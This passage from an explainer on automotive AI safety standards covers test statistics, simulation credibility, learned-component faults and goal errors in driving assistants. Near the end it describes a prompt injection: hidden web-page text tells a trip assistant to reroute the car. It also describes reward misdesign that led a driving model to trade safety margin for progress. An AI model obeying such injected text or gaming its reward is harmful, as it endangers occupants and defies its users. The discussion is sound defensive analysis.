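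This comparison overstates the harm of false braking by treating every instance as a collision, though many would happen with nobody close behind. It also overstates the benefit of the AEB system by assuming it could prevent every rear-end collision, which, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, no such system can do.

### Why the test takes three times as long

To turn the criterion into a test, engineers usually assume that hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution with a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing no events in *T* hours is then

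*P*(no events) = e^(−λ*T*)

Suppose a fleet completes *T* hours without an event. The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

If the criterion is one event in ten million hours, the fleet needs to drive about thirty million hours without an event. Ten million hours without an event would give only about 63 per cent confidence that the criterion is met. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would need more than ten years to reach thirty million hours.

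A single event lengthens the test to about 47 million hours in total under the same method. If the event happens on the first day, the fleet therefore has to drive longer than it would if the engineers could erase the record and start again.

Engineers can reduce the test distance if they know how often an event leads to harm. In the AEB example, the criterion of one false braking every 6 million kilometres requires 18 million kilometres without one. If simulations show that only one false braking in ten would cause a collision, the system can brake falsely ten times as often for the same number of collisions, and 1.8 million kilometres are enough. This reduction depends on how accurately the simulations model the distance at which drivers follow and how fast they react.

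Numerical criteria become harder to meet at higher levels of automation, where no attentive driver corrects the system's errors. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as a current Level 2 system. They note that the usual calculation would require an infeasible amount of testing. Testing as much as the draft suggests is practical, but it would not show that a Level 3 system meets a numerical criterion.

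### Where the assumptions break down

The 3/*T* rule assumes that events are independent, that their rate is constant, and that test drives resemble later use. It also assumes that the testers notice every event and that the software stays the same.

Software updates conflict with the last of these assumptions. If the manufacturer updates the car every month, a thousand test cars driving eight hours a day collect about 240,000 hours on each version. A month without an event supports a claim of at most one event in 80,000 hours, but the criterion is 125 times stricter. To use hours from earlier versions, engineers need separate evidence that the update has not made the car worse.

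A fleet can meet its overall target without enough data to rule out a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose dangerously low sun accounts for one driving hour in 10,000. Thirty million clean hours would meet the fleet's target but include only 3,000 hours in low sun, so the bound for those conditions would be one event in 1,000 hours. For a commuter who spends 30 hours a year driving into low sun, the data could not exclude a 3 per cent chance of an event each year.

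Testers therefore have to choose the mix of test conditions deliberately. In its 2019 example, ISO assigns 15 per cent of the driving to dusk and 5 per cent to fog. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends dividing the overall criterion into separate targets for classes of scenarios, each with its own required coverage and statistical confidence, even for hazards that ISO 26262 rates QM. Separate targets would expose the weak evidence for low sun, but the missing hours of testing would still be needed.

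### Scenario tests and simulation

Scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Engineers can place a dummy truck on a test track at sunset, or vary the height of the sun and the colour of the truck in a simulator. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), provides a framework for this work. An annex covers constrained random testing, which varies scenarios within set limits to find critical ones that engineers did not know about.

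These tests show how a car behaves in a given scenario, but not how often the scenario occurs. A failure rate of one in a hundred simulated approaches could mean one failure a day or one a century on the road, so engineers need traffic data to tell which.

A simulator can also omit the condition that causes a problem. If its camera model does not reproduce glare, a billion simulated kilometres will not reveal a problem with low sun. Until recently, no international standard existed for judging whether a simulator is good enough to provide safety evidence.

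*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 5 November 2026) describes the new ISO/PAS 34506. The document sets out how to assess a simulator's performance, development and use in testing. Assessing its use is important because a simulator that is accurate for dry motorways may be misleading for snow. Transport Canada funded the underlying research and led the project jointly with the University of Warwick.

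Manufacturers can use the results to support applications under UN Regulation No. 185, which was recently adopted for automated driving systems. The regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests, and manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 does not replace those requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated driving developer that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

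Road testing is still necessary, even with better simulation. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving and found that each had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What field data must record

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor the function after release, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was correct. A large customer fleet accumulates driving hours much faster than test drivers can, but its records may lack detail.

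*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies what happens when a record shows that software failed but not how. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative).

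They used conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor describes prior beliefs with one probability distribution and updates it with data. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The result is the lowest confidence obtained from any distribution consistent with those beliefs.

In the example, the assessor begins with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target, and needs 95 per cent confidence in a chosen limit on its failure rate. As long as the monitor makes no errors, all versions of the calculation give the same result. Then one failure occurs after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who does not know the type of error needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who knows it needs about 10 trillion.

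The detailed calculation requires more evidence because it takes into account that one type of failure might have been almost impossible in a good monitor. If that type occurs, it is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor has no grounds for setting a minimum probability for each type of failure, no amount of later success restores the confidence. The coarse record hides this possibility, so a calculation that looks cautious can be far too optimistic.

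When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the worst result. Recording the types is better, but can be difficult. If a car brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without it, and their answer depends on a model.

The study's targets are illustrative and do not translate into accidents per hour. Its main calculations treat each decision as independent, although a monitor makes many decisions in almost identical conditions. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, confidence rose at first with the number of error-free decisions but later fell, because a very long error-free run might only mean that the conditions had stayed easy.

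### From a vehicle target to a limit on missed detections

The team building the perception system cannot work out from a whole-vehicle target alone how good its detector must be. A camera-based detector may examine ten images a second, and missing a truck in one image is usually harmless. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a method for calculating which patterns of errors are dangerous.

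The method starts with the vehicle and works back to the sensors. In its main example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car should brake gently for 15 seconds and stop 5 metres short of the vehicle. Engineers first confirm that this planned behaviour is safe. They then interrupt the braking in a mathematical model and calculate the worst outcome for each total interruption time, assuming the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared once braking resumes.

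| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 seconds | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 37 km/h | S2 |
| More than 3.57 seconds | 54 km/h | S3 |

Next, the engineers ask which perception errors could interrupt the braking for that long. The detector processes 150 images during the approach. A tracker between the detector and the brakes keeps an object in memory for a few images after the detector loses it. This software can make up for missed detections but does not add any, so the engineers can leave it out of the analysis as a conservative assumption. They conclude that fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 images cannot cause a collision in this scenario.

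The vehicle-level target determines a limit for the detector. Suppose the manufacturer allows one collision of this kind in ten million hours, and a car makes such an approach once every ten hours. Ten million hours then include one million approaches, so the detector may miss the vehicle in 19 or more images during at most one approach in a million.

An average error rate would not be enough to check this limit. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 1 per cent of all images. If the misses are independent, the chance of 19 or more in one approach is less than one in a hundred trillion. But if the detector instead misses the vehicle in every image of one approach out of a hundred, for example because of glare, the average is still 1 per cent and the detector exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000.

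The 3/*T* rule also applies to approaches. To support a limit of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need three million approaches without the dangerous pattern. At 15 seconds each, that is 12,500 hours of recordings. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take thirty million hours, since each car makes one such approach every ten hours. However, engineers can stage approaches or gather recordings from customers' cars, and they can run a new version of the detector on the same recordings after an update. The recordings must cover the conditions the car will meet, but the engineers need not identify every triggering condition. This is useful because they often can't tell why a neural network missed an object.

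MoSAFE's developers compared the model with a complete automated driving system in a detailed simulator, using settings matched to that system. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed images would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each number of missed images, there were no collisions with 23, collisions in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The model's limit was too cautious, mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate harder while images were being missed than it did.

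The result covers missed detections of a stopped vehicle. Engineers would need a separate analysis for a road sign that the detector reports as a vehicle, to find how long false braking can last before the car behind hits the braking car. If a detector exceeds either limit, engineers can improve it, make the car keep larger safety margins, or change the ODD to exclude the conditions that cause the errors.

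## Fault or insufficiency? Learned components between the two standards

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not firm, because ISO accepts that engineers could also regard a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault.

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 divides the causes of hazardous events among the standards. It assigns faults in electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 alone. It lists both standards for other causes, including those in the vehicle's surroundings, such as weather. Engineers can use the table only if they already know whether a cause is a fault or an insufficiency, and with a trained neural network they may not know.

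### Why the line depends on a specification

To recognise a fault, engineers need a specification of the correct behaviour in each case. Unlike a brake controller, a perception system has at best an incomplete specification.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example requirement for a perception system, that it must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a distance error of at most 1 metre. BMW used the framework for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The requirement specifies a result but does not define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Nobody has a complete definition, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The examples give the right answer only for the images they contain, but the requirement applies to every image the camera will take.

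Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system can meet such a requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always find violations. If the requirement is read literally, every missed pedestrian is a systematic fault, and engineers following ISO 26262 are supposed to resolve each error they identify. ISO 21448 allows almost the opposite reading, because ISO describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the technology. A developer who knows that the network misses one pedestrian in 100,000 could count those misses as nominal rather than as faults. Werling and colleagues reply that the intended behaviour is "certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian". They add that outside the car industry, engineers treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety.

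Engineers can avoid some of this dispute by specifying a rate, such as detection in 95 per cent of images. A single miss then doesn't violate the specification, but engineers must test many images to find out whether the network meets it.

In 2018, before ISO had published anything on SOTIF, Salay and Czarnecki assessed whether each software requirement in ISO 26262 could apply to a network trained on labelled examples, and proposed new requirements where they found gaps. ISO later included its own gap analysis in the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, along with an annex on identifying software units in a neural network. Engineers need such units because ISO 26262 requires them to test software unit by unit, and a network does not divide into functions the way hand-written code does.

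### Six cases on the boundary

These cases all concern the network that detects trucks in the example car.

| Case | Standard | What the classification changes |
|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in the stored weights | ISO 26262 | Engineers protect the memory and leave the network alone |
| The training code has a bug | ISO 26262 | Engineers correct the code before they collect more data |
| Annotators label images wrongly | Either | How many wrong labels can remain |
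| The data lack a class of object | Depends on the written specification | Who is responsible, but not the remedy |
| Unusual weather defeats the camera | ISO 21448, unless the weather damages hardware | Engineers have nothing to repair |
| A retrained version gets worse on old scenarios | Either | Whether an overall improvement is enough for release |

A flipped bit in memory can change one of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a common 32-bit format, one flip can change a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while another changes it by only 0.00000006. Both are random hardware failures. ISO 26262 requires evidence that such failures are rare enough and that the safety mechanisms catch them, for example from tests in which engineers flip bits on purpose. The released file specifies exactly what the memory should contain, so a checksum can detect the change without any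 information about trucks. However, a flip with a small effect might make the network miss trucks only in low sun, which would look like an insufficiency until somebody compared the stored weights with the released ones.

Suppose a bug in the training program shifts the outline around every truck 20 pixels to the left. The software in the car has no bug and runs the network exactly as trained. ISO 26262 covers the mistake through its rules for software tools. Engineers assess whether a tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related system and how likely they would be to notice it. If they might not notice, they need evidence that the tool is reliable. Engineers who saw only the poor test results might diagnose an insufficiency and add more training images, but the program would shift the new outlines too.

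Annotators who overlook half-hidden trucks when labelling data make a human mistake during development, as a programmer does when writing a bug. The resulting network performs poorly, which is an insufficiency. ISO 26262 would call for evidence that the process prevents and catches such mistakes, and ISO 21448 for evidence that the car performs well enough when trucks are half hidden.

Checking the labels helps with both faults and insufficiencies. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes such checks in a worked example for the British standards body BSI, using a network that detects stop signs. The annotators learn to label partly hidden signs individually, and the team then inspects a random sample of the labels. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the team can claim an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.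 In a set of a million labels, that still allows almost 10,000 errors, all of which could involve partly hidden signs. An engineer who regards wrong labels as faults has to correct every one that turns up, while one who regards them as a source of insufficiency can stop when the remaining risk is acceptable.

If no training image shows an overturned truck, the car may not recognise one. Under ISO's definitions, this would be an insufficient specification if the engineers never listed overturned trucks, as with the uncommon road sign. If they did list them but the data team forgot to collect the images, the network deviates from a written requirement and the omission is arguably a systematic fault, even though the network is the same in both cases. Werling and colleagues similarly argue that ISO 26262 covers potholes only if the item definition includes a requirement to adapt to bad road surfaces.

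ISO 21448 requires evidence of a systematic search for situations that the specification omits. Such omissions are easy to make. Hawkins's team trains a network for British roads on about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, but none of the checks Hawkins lists adds signs that exist only there. Whether the gap is classed as a fault or an insufficiency, engineers can collect the missing images, rely on another sensor or restrict the ODD. The classification could still matter in a contract, because the manufacturer may have written the specification and a supplier may have assembled the data.

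Freezing fog can let moisture into a connector and cause a short circuit, which is a fault. More often it just makes the image hazy, which makes the fog a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Engineers then need evidence of how the network performs as the fog thickens and how often such fog occurs. Hawkins's team adds artificial haze to images in steps and finds that the network keeps its required accuracy up to a setting of 0.5. That figure is useful only if the team can relate it to real fog. The classification greatly affects the engineering work, because a second identical camera would help if the first one broke, but fog would blur the images from both.

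Suppose a network misses the truck in 10 of 10,000 recorded approaches. After retraining, it misses the truck in only 6, but the old version handled 4 of those correctly. Under ISO 21448, four scenarios have moved from the known safe area to the known hazardous area, and the manufacturer could accept them if the total risk has fallen. Under ISO 26262, engineers must analyse the impact of a change and repeat the affected tests, and they could treat the four misses as new faults to remove before release. Either way, they need the old recordings. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to operation.

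Classifying a problem as a "fault" or an "insufficiency" is clearest and most useful when engineers have an exact reference, such as a released file or a correct training program. For problems with labels, missing classes or retraining, engineers need to know where the error arose and how much risk remains, and they can't determine either from the classification.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 handles the overlap

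ISO/PAS 8800 covers all six cases in one document. Its scope includes undesired behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. The older standards still apply. Engineers must meet the requirements of ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and what Hawkins calls "classic systematic faults", and ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not interpret the road. For example, it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not.

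In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI error is part of a chain of cause and effect. Engineers assign its root cause to a class and separately classify the error by its impact on safety. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) says a root cause may lie in the safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. For the overturned truck, engineers would check whether it was missing from the requirements or the dataset so that they know what to correct.

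The AI safety life cycle begins with requirements that engineers have derived for the whole vehicle and allocated to the AI system. In Hawkins's example there are three:

- The network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of images without one.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

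At ten images a second, the second requirement still allows one false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the software that decides when to brake must be able to ignore isolated detections.

The team converts these requirements into a measure suited to training a network. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it outlines them. The network must score at least 0.90. The team must also justify this threshold, because a combined score could hide a weakness in one of the three.

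Dataset requirements follow from the network's requirements. Hawkins groups them under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For completeness, the images must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels he lists for these six features produce 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the total is 74,304, which is more than the images in the whole set, though some combinations cannot occur. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and uses generative AI to add synthetic ones. People then inspect a random sample of these to check that they are realistic.

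The balance requirement calls for the same number of images of each sign. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are rare in the data, so the team merges them into one class. This balances the dataset, but the network no longer learns to tell those signs apart. That may be harmless if the car should react to all of them in the same way, but the team needs to justify this in its safety case.

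For the final tests, people who did not develop the network assemble a separate dataset with extra difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If the network fails a requirement, or meets it for only some possible inputs, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who could add a sensor or restrict the ODD. The cycle continues after release with field monitoring and retraining.

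Every stage contributes to an assurance argument, which is the part of the safety case that concerns the AI system. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project must make its own argument. ISO sets no threshold, so one team could justify 0.90 and another 0.95, and both could conform. Assessors therefore have to judge the reasoning. The argument is harder to make for a network that somebody else trained. Hawkins's team starts from one developed for an autonomous truck and argues that the driving scenes are similar enough, but a supplier of a general-purpose model may not disclose enough about its training for such an argument.

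ISO/PAS 8800 does not remove the boundary between faults and insufficiencies, but it does give engineers one process in which to deal with both.

### A battery monitor as the boundary

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE draw the line between the two standards by component instead of by kind of failure. Their example is a neural network that estimates the charge remaining in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low during charging, the battery may overcharge, overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which the heating sustains itself.

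One proposed design adds a conventional monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block an unsafe estimate from the network. Engineers develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. This design is attractive because the monitor is simple enough to specify completely. However, if the monitor does not catch every dangerous failure, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

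Skoglund and colleagues tested how sensitive an existing network of this kind is to corrupted data. In each run they forced one bit in the voltage, current or temperature readings to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimated charge, followed by current and then temperature, even though forcing bits to 0 had changed the temperature readings the most. The size of the disturbance in the input was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in the output.

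One fault, which forced a single bit of the voltage readings to 1, had a significant effect only when the charge was below about 44 per cent. The network receives readings scaled to between 0 and 1. For readings from 0.5 up to 1, that bit is already 1, so the fault changes nothing. Below 0.5, it can multiply the reading by four. A short test on a well-charged battery would therefore miss it. This is a hardware fault, but it stays hidden until a particular operating condition activates it, much as a triggering condition activates an insufficiency.

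The experiment supports the case for a monitor but does not show that the proposed one works, because Skoglund and colleagues left its evaluation for later. They corrupted the network's inputs, not its weights, and their data came from discharging, although the most serious hazard arises during charging. The design also suits a battery better than a camera, because engineers can specify safe limits for voltage and temperature, but a monitor that catches missed trucks has to recognise trucks itself.

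### Can a QM component be dangerous?

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by four Qualcomm engineers, argues that a component rated QM can still cause harm, although some engineers take the rating to mean that it can't. In its example, a Level 2 feature lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the perception system places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

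In the HARA, the engineers rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and so give QM. Under ISO 21448 they again choose S2 and C2, but a low exposure rating cannot end the analysis, so they must assess the remaining risk. They conclude that AI-based perception components need a full SOTIF analysis even when rated QM, and that ISO/PAS 8800 should apply if the analysis finds a hazard.

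The two standards do not contradict each other here, since a QM rating has never exempted a component from ISO 21448. The engineers are arguing against a misunderstanding, but they give no data on how common it is. They also assume in their example that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so the example shows that a QM component can create a serious risk, but not that this happens often.

A higher rating would not solve the problem either, because a fault-free perception system could still confuse the two roads.

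The Qualcomm engineers also derive requirements for the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. It must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, five updates a second add up to 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99 per cent requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, although the ten-hour limit allows only one. The requirements are presented as a proof of concept, but the discrepancy illustrates how hard it is to choose numbers for a component without deriving them from a target for the vehicle.

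### Who derives the targets for Level 3?

Werling and colleagues object that the process in ISO/PAS 8800 starts from error rates and other performance requirements for the AI component, and so assumes that engineers have already derived these from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. They argue that the existing standards do not explain how to do this for Level 3 and above.

At Level 2 the problem is smaller because a driver is watching. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could steer too hard for a driver to correct. A simple limit on the steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents this and doesn't depend on recognising anything on the road. The driver can correct milder errors, so a target such as one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a manufacturer can test for that on the road. At Level 3, with no driver to correct errors, the target is so much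 stricter that road tests alone would take far too long.

Hawkins's example supports the objection. He starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which he says comes from an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but he does not show the analysis. The later steps are careful, but they all depend on that number.

The lack of a derivation in ISO/PAS 8800 is defensible, because ISO explicitly leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083, but the gap remains. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a numerical criterion for Level 3 and above, but complain that it is vague about how to do this and only mentions the essential statistical methods.

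A better reply is that engineers can do the work with methods from outside the standards. MoSAFE is one such method. Werling and colleagues offer a broader framework, and illustrate part of it with three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, that trigger the brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

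*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy snow blinds all three in one encounter out of 10,000, the true probability of failure is at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues first assume independence, then analyse dependent performance in a separate step. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, and BMW's system drives only in slow motorway traffic. Their work shows that a manufacturer can derive the targets for a Level 3 system, but BMW had to go beyond the published standards to do so.

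### The ISO 8800 series and the Chinese-led project

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part PAS. It now plans a series of full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers vocabulary. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and the life cycle for any AI technology or application. Both were registered on the same day in October. Later parts can add application examples and detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 alone are therefore unlikely to settle how to derive targets for a Level 3 car.

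A project with more specific aims became public a month earlier, on 8 September 2026, when China Radio International reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that China was leading an international standard on automotive AI safety for the first time. Experts from China and the United States lead the project jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and other countries. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that the standard would turn general principles into measurable criteria for automated driving. He gave a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this rate among AI subsystems in different scenarios, which is the step that Werling and colleagues find missing.

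No published document shows that this project is part of the ISO 8800 series. The news report gives no ISO number, and its description of the project does not fit part 1, which defines vocabulary, or part 2, which is meant for any application. ISO had also listed part 1 as a proposal since 3 March, six months before the Chinese announcement. The project could become a later part of the series. It could also be ISO's planned technical report on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety, which began on 2 June and has a similar subject. However, a technical report would not normally set requirements such as a maximum failure rate.

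The proposed rate would be easy to test. By the 3/*T* rule, 30,000 hours without a failure would support it with 95 per cent confidence, and a thousand test cars driving eight hours a day would collect those hours in less than four days. But a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year could have 40,000 failures a year and still meet the limit. It is unclear how serious those failures would be, because Li's remarks do not specify whether an incident is a collision, a dangerous manoeuvre or a brief loss of detection that another sensor covers. If the acceptable rate of collisions were one in ten million hours, no more than one incident in a thousand could end in a collision, and engineers would need separate evidence for that proportion.

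## When the system's goal itself is wrong

Engineers can count how often a detector misses trucks because they know it is supposed to find trucks. They have no such reference for the trip assistant in the example car, because its agent goal, the outcome it is pursuing at a given moment, does not exist until the driver speaks. The assistant may then execute every step correctly and still be pursuing the wrong goal.

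### Where goals sit in a vehicle

A car that uses AI can have goals in five places.

| Place | In the example car | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "I have to catch a five o'clock flight" | The driver, during the trip |
| Trip objective | Reach the terminal by a quarter past four | The assistant, from the request |
| Driving policy | Follow other cars at a gap of one to two seconds | Engineers, before release |
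| Cost or reward function | A score for progress, safety margin and comfort | Engineers, before training or planning |
| Learned goal | Whatever the trained network's choices favour in practice | Training |

The trip objective can differ from the request because the assistant has to fill in what the driver left out, such as the time needed for check-in. ISO defines a driving policy as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" of the vehicle. The policy mainly limits how the car may pursue an objective. In the example, it includes the range of driving styles the manufacturer permits.

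A cost function gives a planner a number to minimise when it compares possible paths. A reward function gives a network a number to maximise during training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the two as the same thing with opposite signs. At each step of a drive, the reward function *R* assigns a number to the situation *s*, the action *a* and the situation that follows. The total for a whole drive τ is

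*G*(τ) = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Training searches for the behaviour with the highest average total reward. If the reward function leaves out something people care about, better training will not add it.

One common score is PDMS, from the driving benchmark NAVSIM. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision, language and action, gives a formula that amounts to

PDMS = 100 × *N* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*C*)/12

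*N* measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and *D* measures whether it stays on the drivable area. *P* measures progress, *T* whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, and *C* comfort. If *N* or *D* is zero, the whole score is zero.

Nobody writes down a learned goal, so engineers have to infer it from tests. *GWMDriveVLA* fine-tuned driving models with PDMS as the reward, which raised the score by 4.1 to 4.8 points in three comparisons on clear images. It also fine-tuned a model that had already learned to cope with degraded images. On blurred images, this lowered the model's score by 0.58 points for time to collision and 0.28 for at-fault collisions, but raised it by 0.29 for progress. The model made more progress at the expense of its safety margin. The changes are small on a 100-point scale, but no engineer had asked for this behaviour,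 and tests on clear images alone would have missed it.

### Five kinds of goal error

A driver who says "stay right on his bumper until he moves over" is making an unacceptable request. The assistant should refuse, even though it interprets the request correctly and could carry it out by selecting the shortest headway.

An assistant can misread an acceptable request. A driver who feels ill might say "pull over here", meaning at the service area two kilometres ahead, and the assistant might stop the car on the hard shoulder. According to *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which deals with language-model agents in cars, real requests are frequently incomplete or ambiguous, so the agent must either infer what is missing or ask for it. Asking takes time, and a car at 108 km/h travels 120 metres during a four-second exchange. If the software mishears "pull over"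 as "pull out", engineers can find the error by comparing the transcript with the recording, but if it misreads the request, they cannot determine from the recording which stopping place the driver meant.

Engineers may also choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for their goal, that does not match what they meant. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training driving systems by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such hints are tempting because they can speed up learning by giving the network feedback before the end of a drive, when much of the drive's value becomes clear. But if the car ahead starts to swerve, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the network from moving away. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of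 methods, and keeping any hints separate from the true reward.

Missing terms cause a similar problem, because training a network on a score neither rewards nor penalizes anything the score omits. PDMS has no separate term for obeying navigation commands. *DriveReward* (2026) describes adding a command score to PDMS for training.

Sometimes each goal is legitimate, but the system resolves a conflict between them badly. Yu and colleagues ask whether a car carrying a passenger with a medical emergency should break minor traffic rules to reach a hospital sooner. The passenger may die if the car waits at a red light on an empty road at night, but running every red light endangers other people. The shortened headway on the way to the airport is the same kind of error, since punctuality and a safe gap are both reasonable aims.

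Knox and colleagues suggest a way to expose such errors in a reward function. Engineers calculate how much risk the function would accept in return for a benefit, then compare the result with what people would accept. Suppose a cautious plan scores 0.52 for progress and full marks for everything else, which gives a PDMS of 80. A faster plan scores 0.64 for progress and would reach 85, but it has a probability *p* of an at-fault collision, which would reduce the score to zero. The faster plan has the higher average whenever

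85(1 − *p*) > 80, so *p* < 0.059

Used as a reward, the score therefore favours the faster plan even if it causes a collision one time in twenty, a risk no passenger would accept. NAVSIM introduced PDMS to compare driving systems on a benchmark, and a real network may seldom face this exact choice, but the calculation shows how a sensible-looking formula can contain an unintended value judgement.

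Changing the weights would not settle whose judgement should count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with an interest in how a car drives. In 2021 they found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves these groups. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists conflicting objectives among the main challenges, and notes that the right balance depends on the region, weather and type of road.

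Finally, untrusted input can alter a goal. For example, while booking airport parking, the assistant might read a car park operator's web page containing hidden text that instructs AI systems to send their vehicles to a site 12 kilometres from the terminal. If the assistant treats this text as an instruction, the car has a destination the driver never requested. Yu and colleagues warn of this kind of manipulation, through an agent's reasoning or its external tools. A checksum would not reveal this manipulation, because nothing in the car's memory has been corrupted.

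### The argument that ISO 21448 is enough

An engineer could accept all five kinds of error and still see no need for a third layer of assurance. The argument has three steps:

1. ISO 21448 covers hazards that result from an insufficient specification.
2. If a system without faults pursues a wrong goal, its specification either required that goal or failed to rule it out.
3. A hazardous wrong goal is therefore an insufficient specification, and ISO 21448 already covers it.

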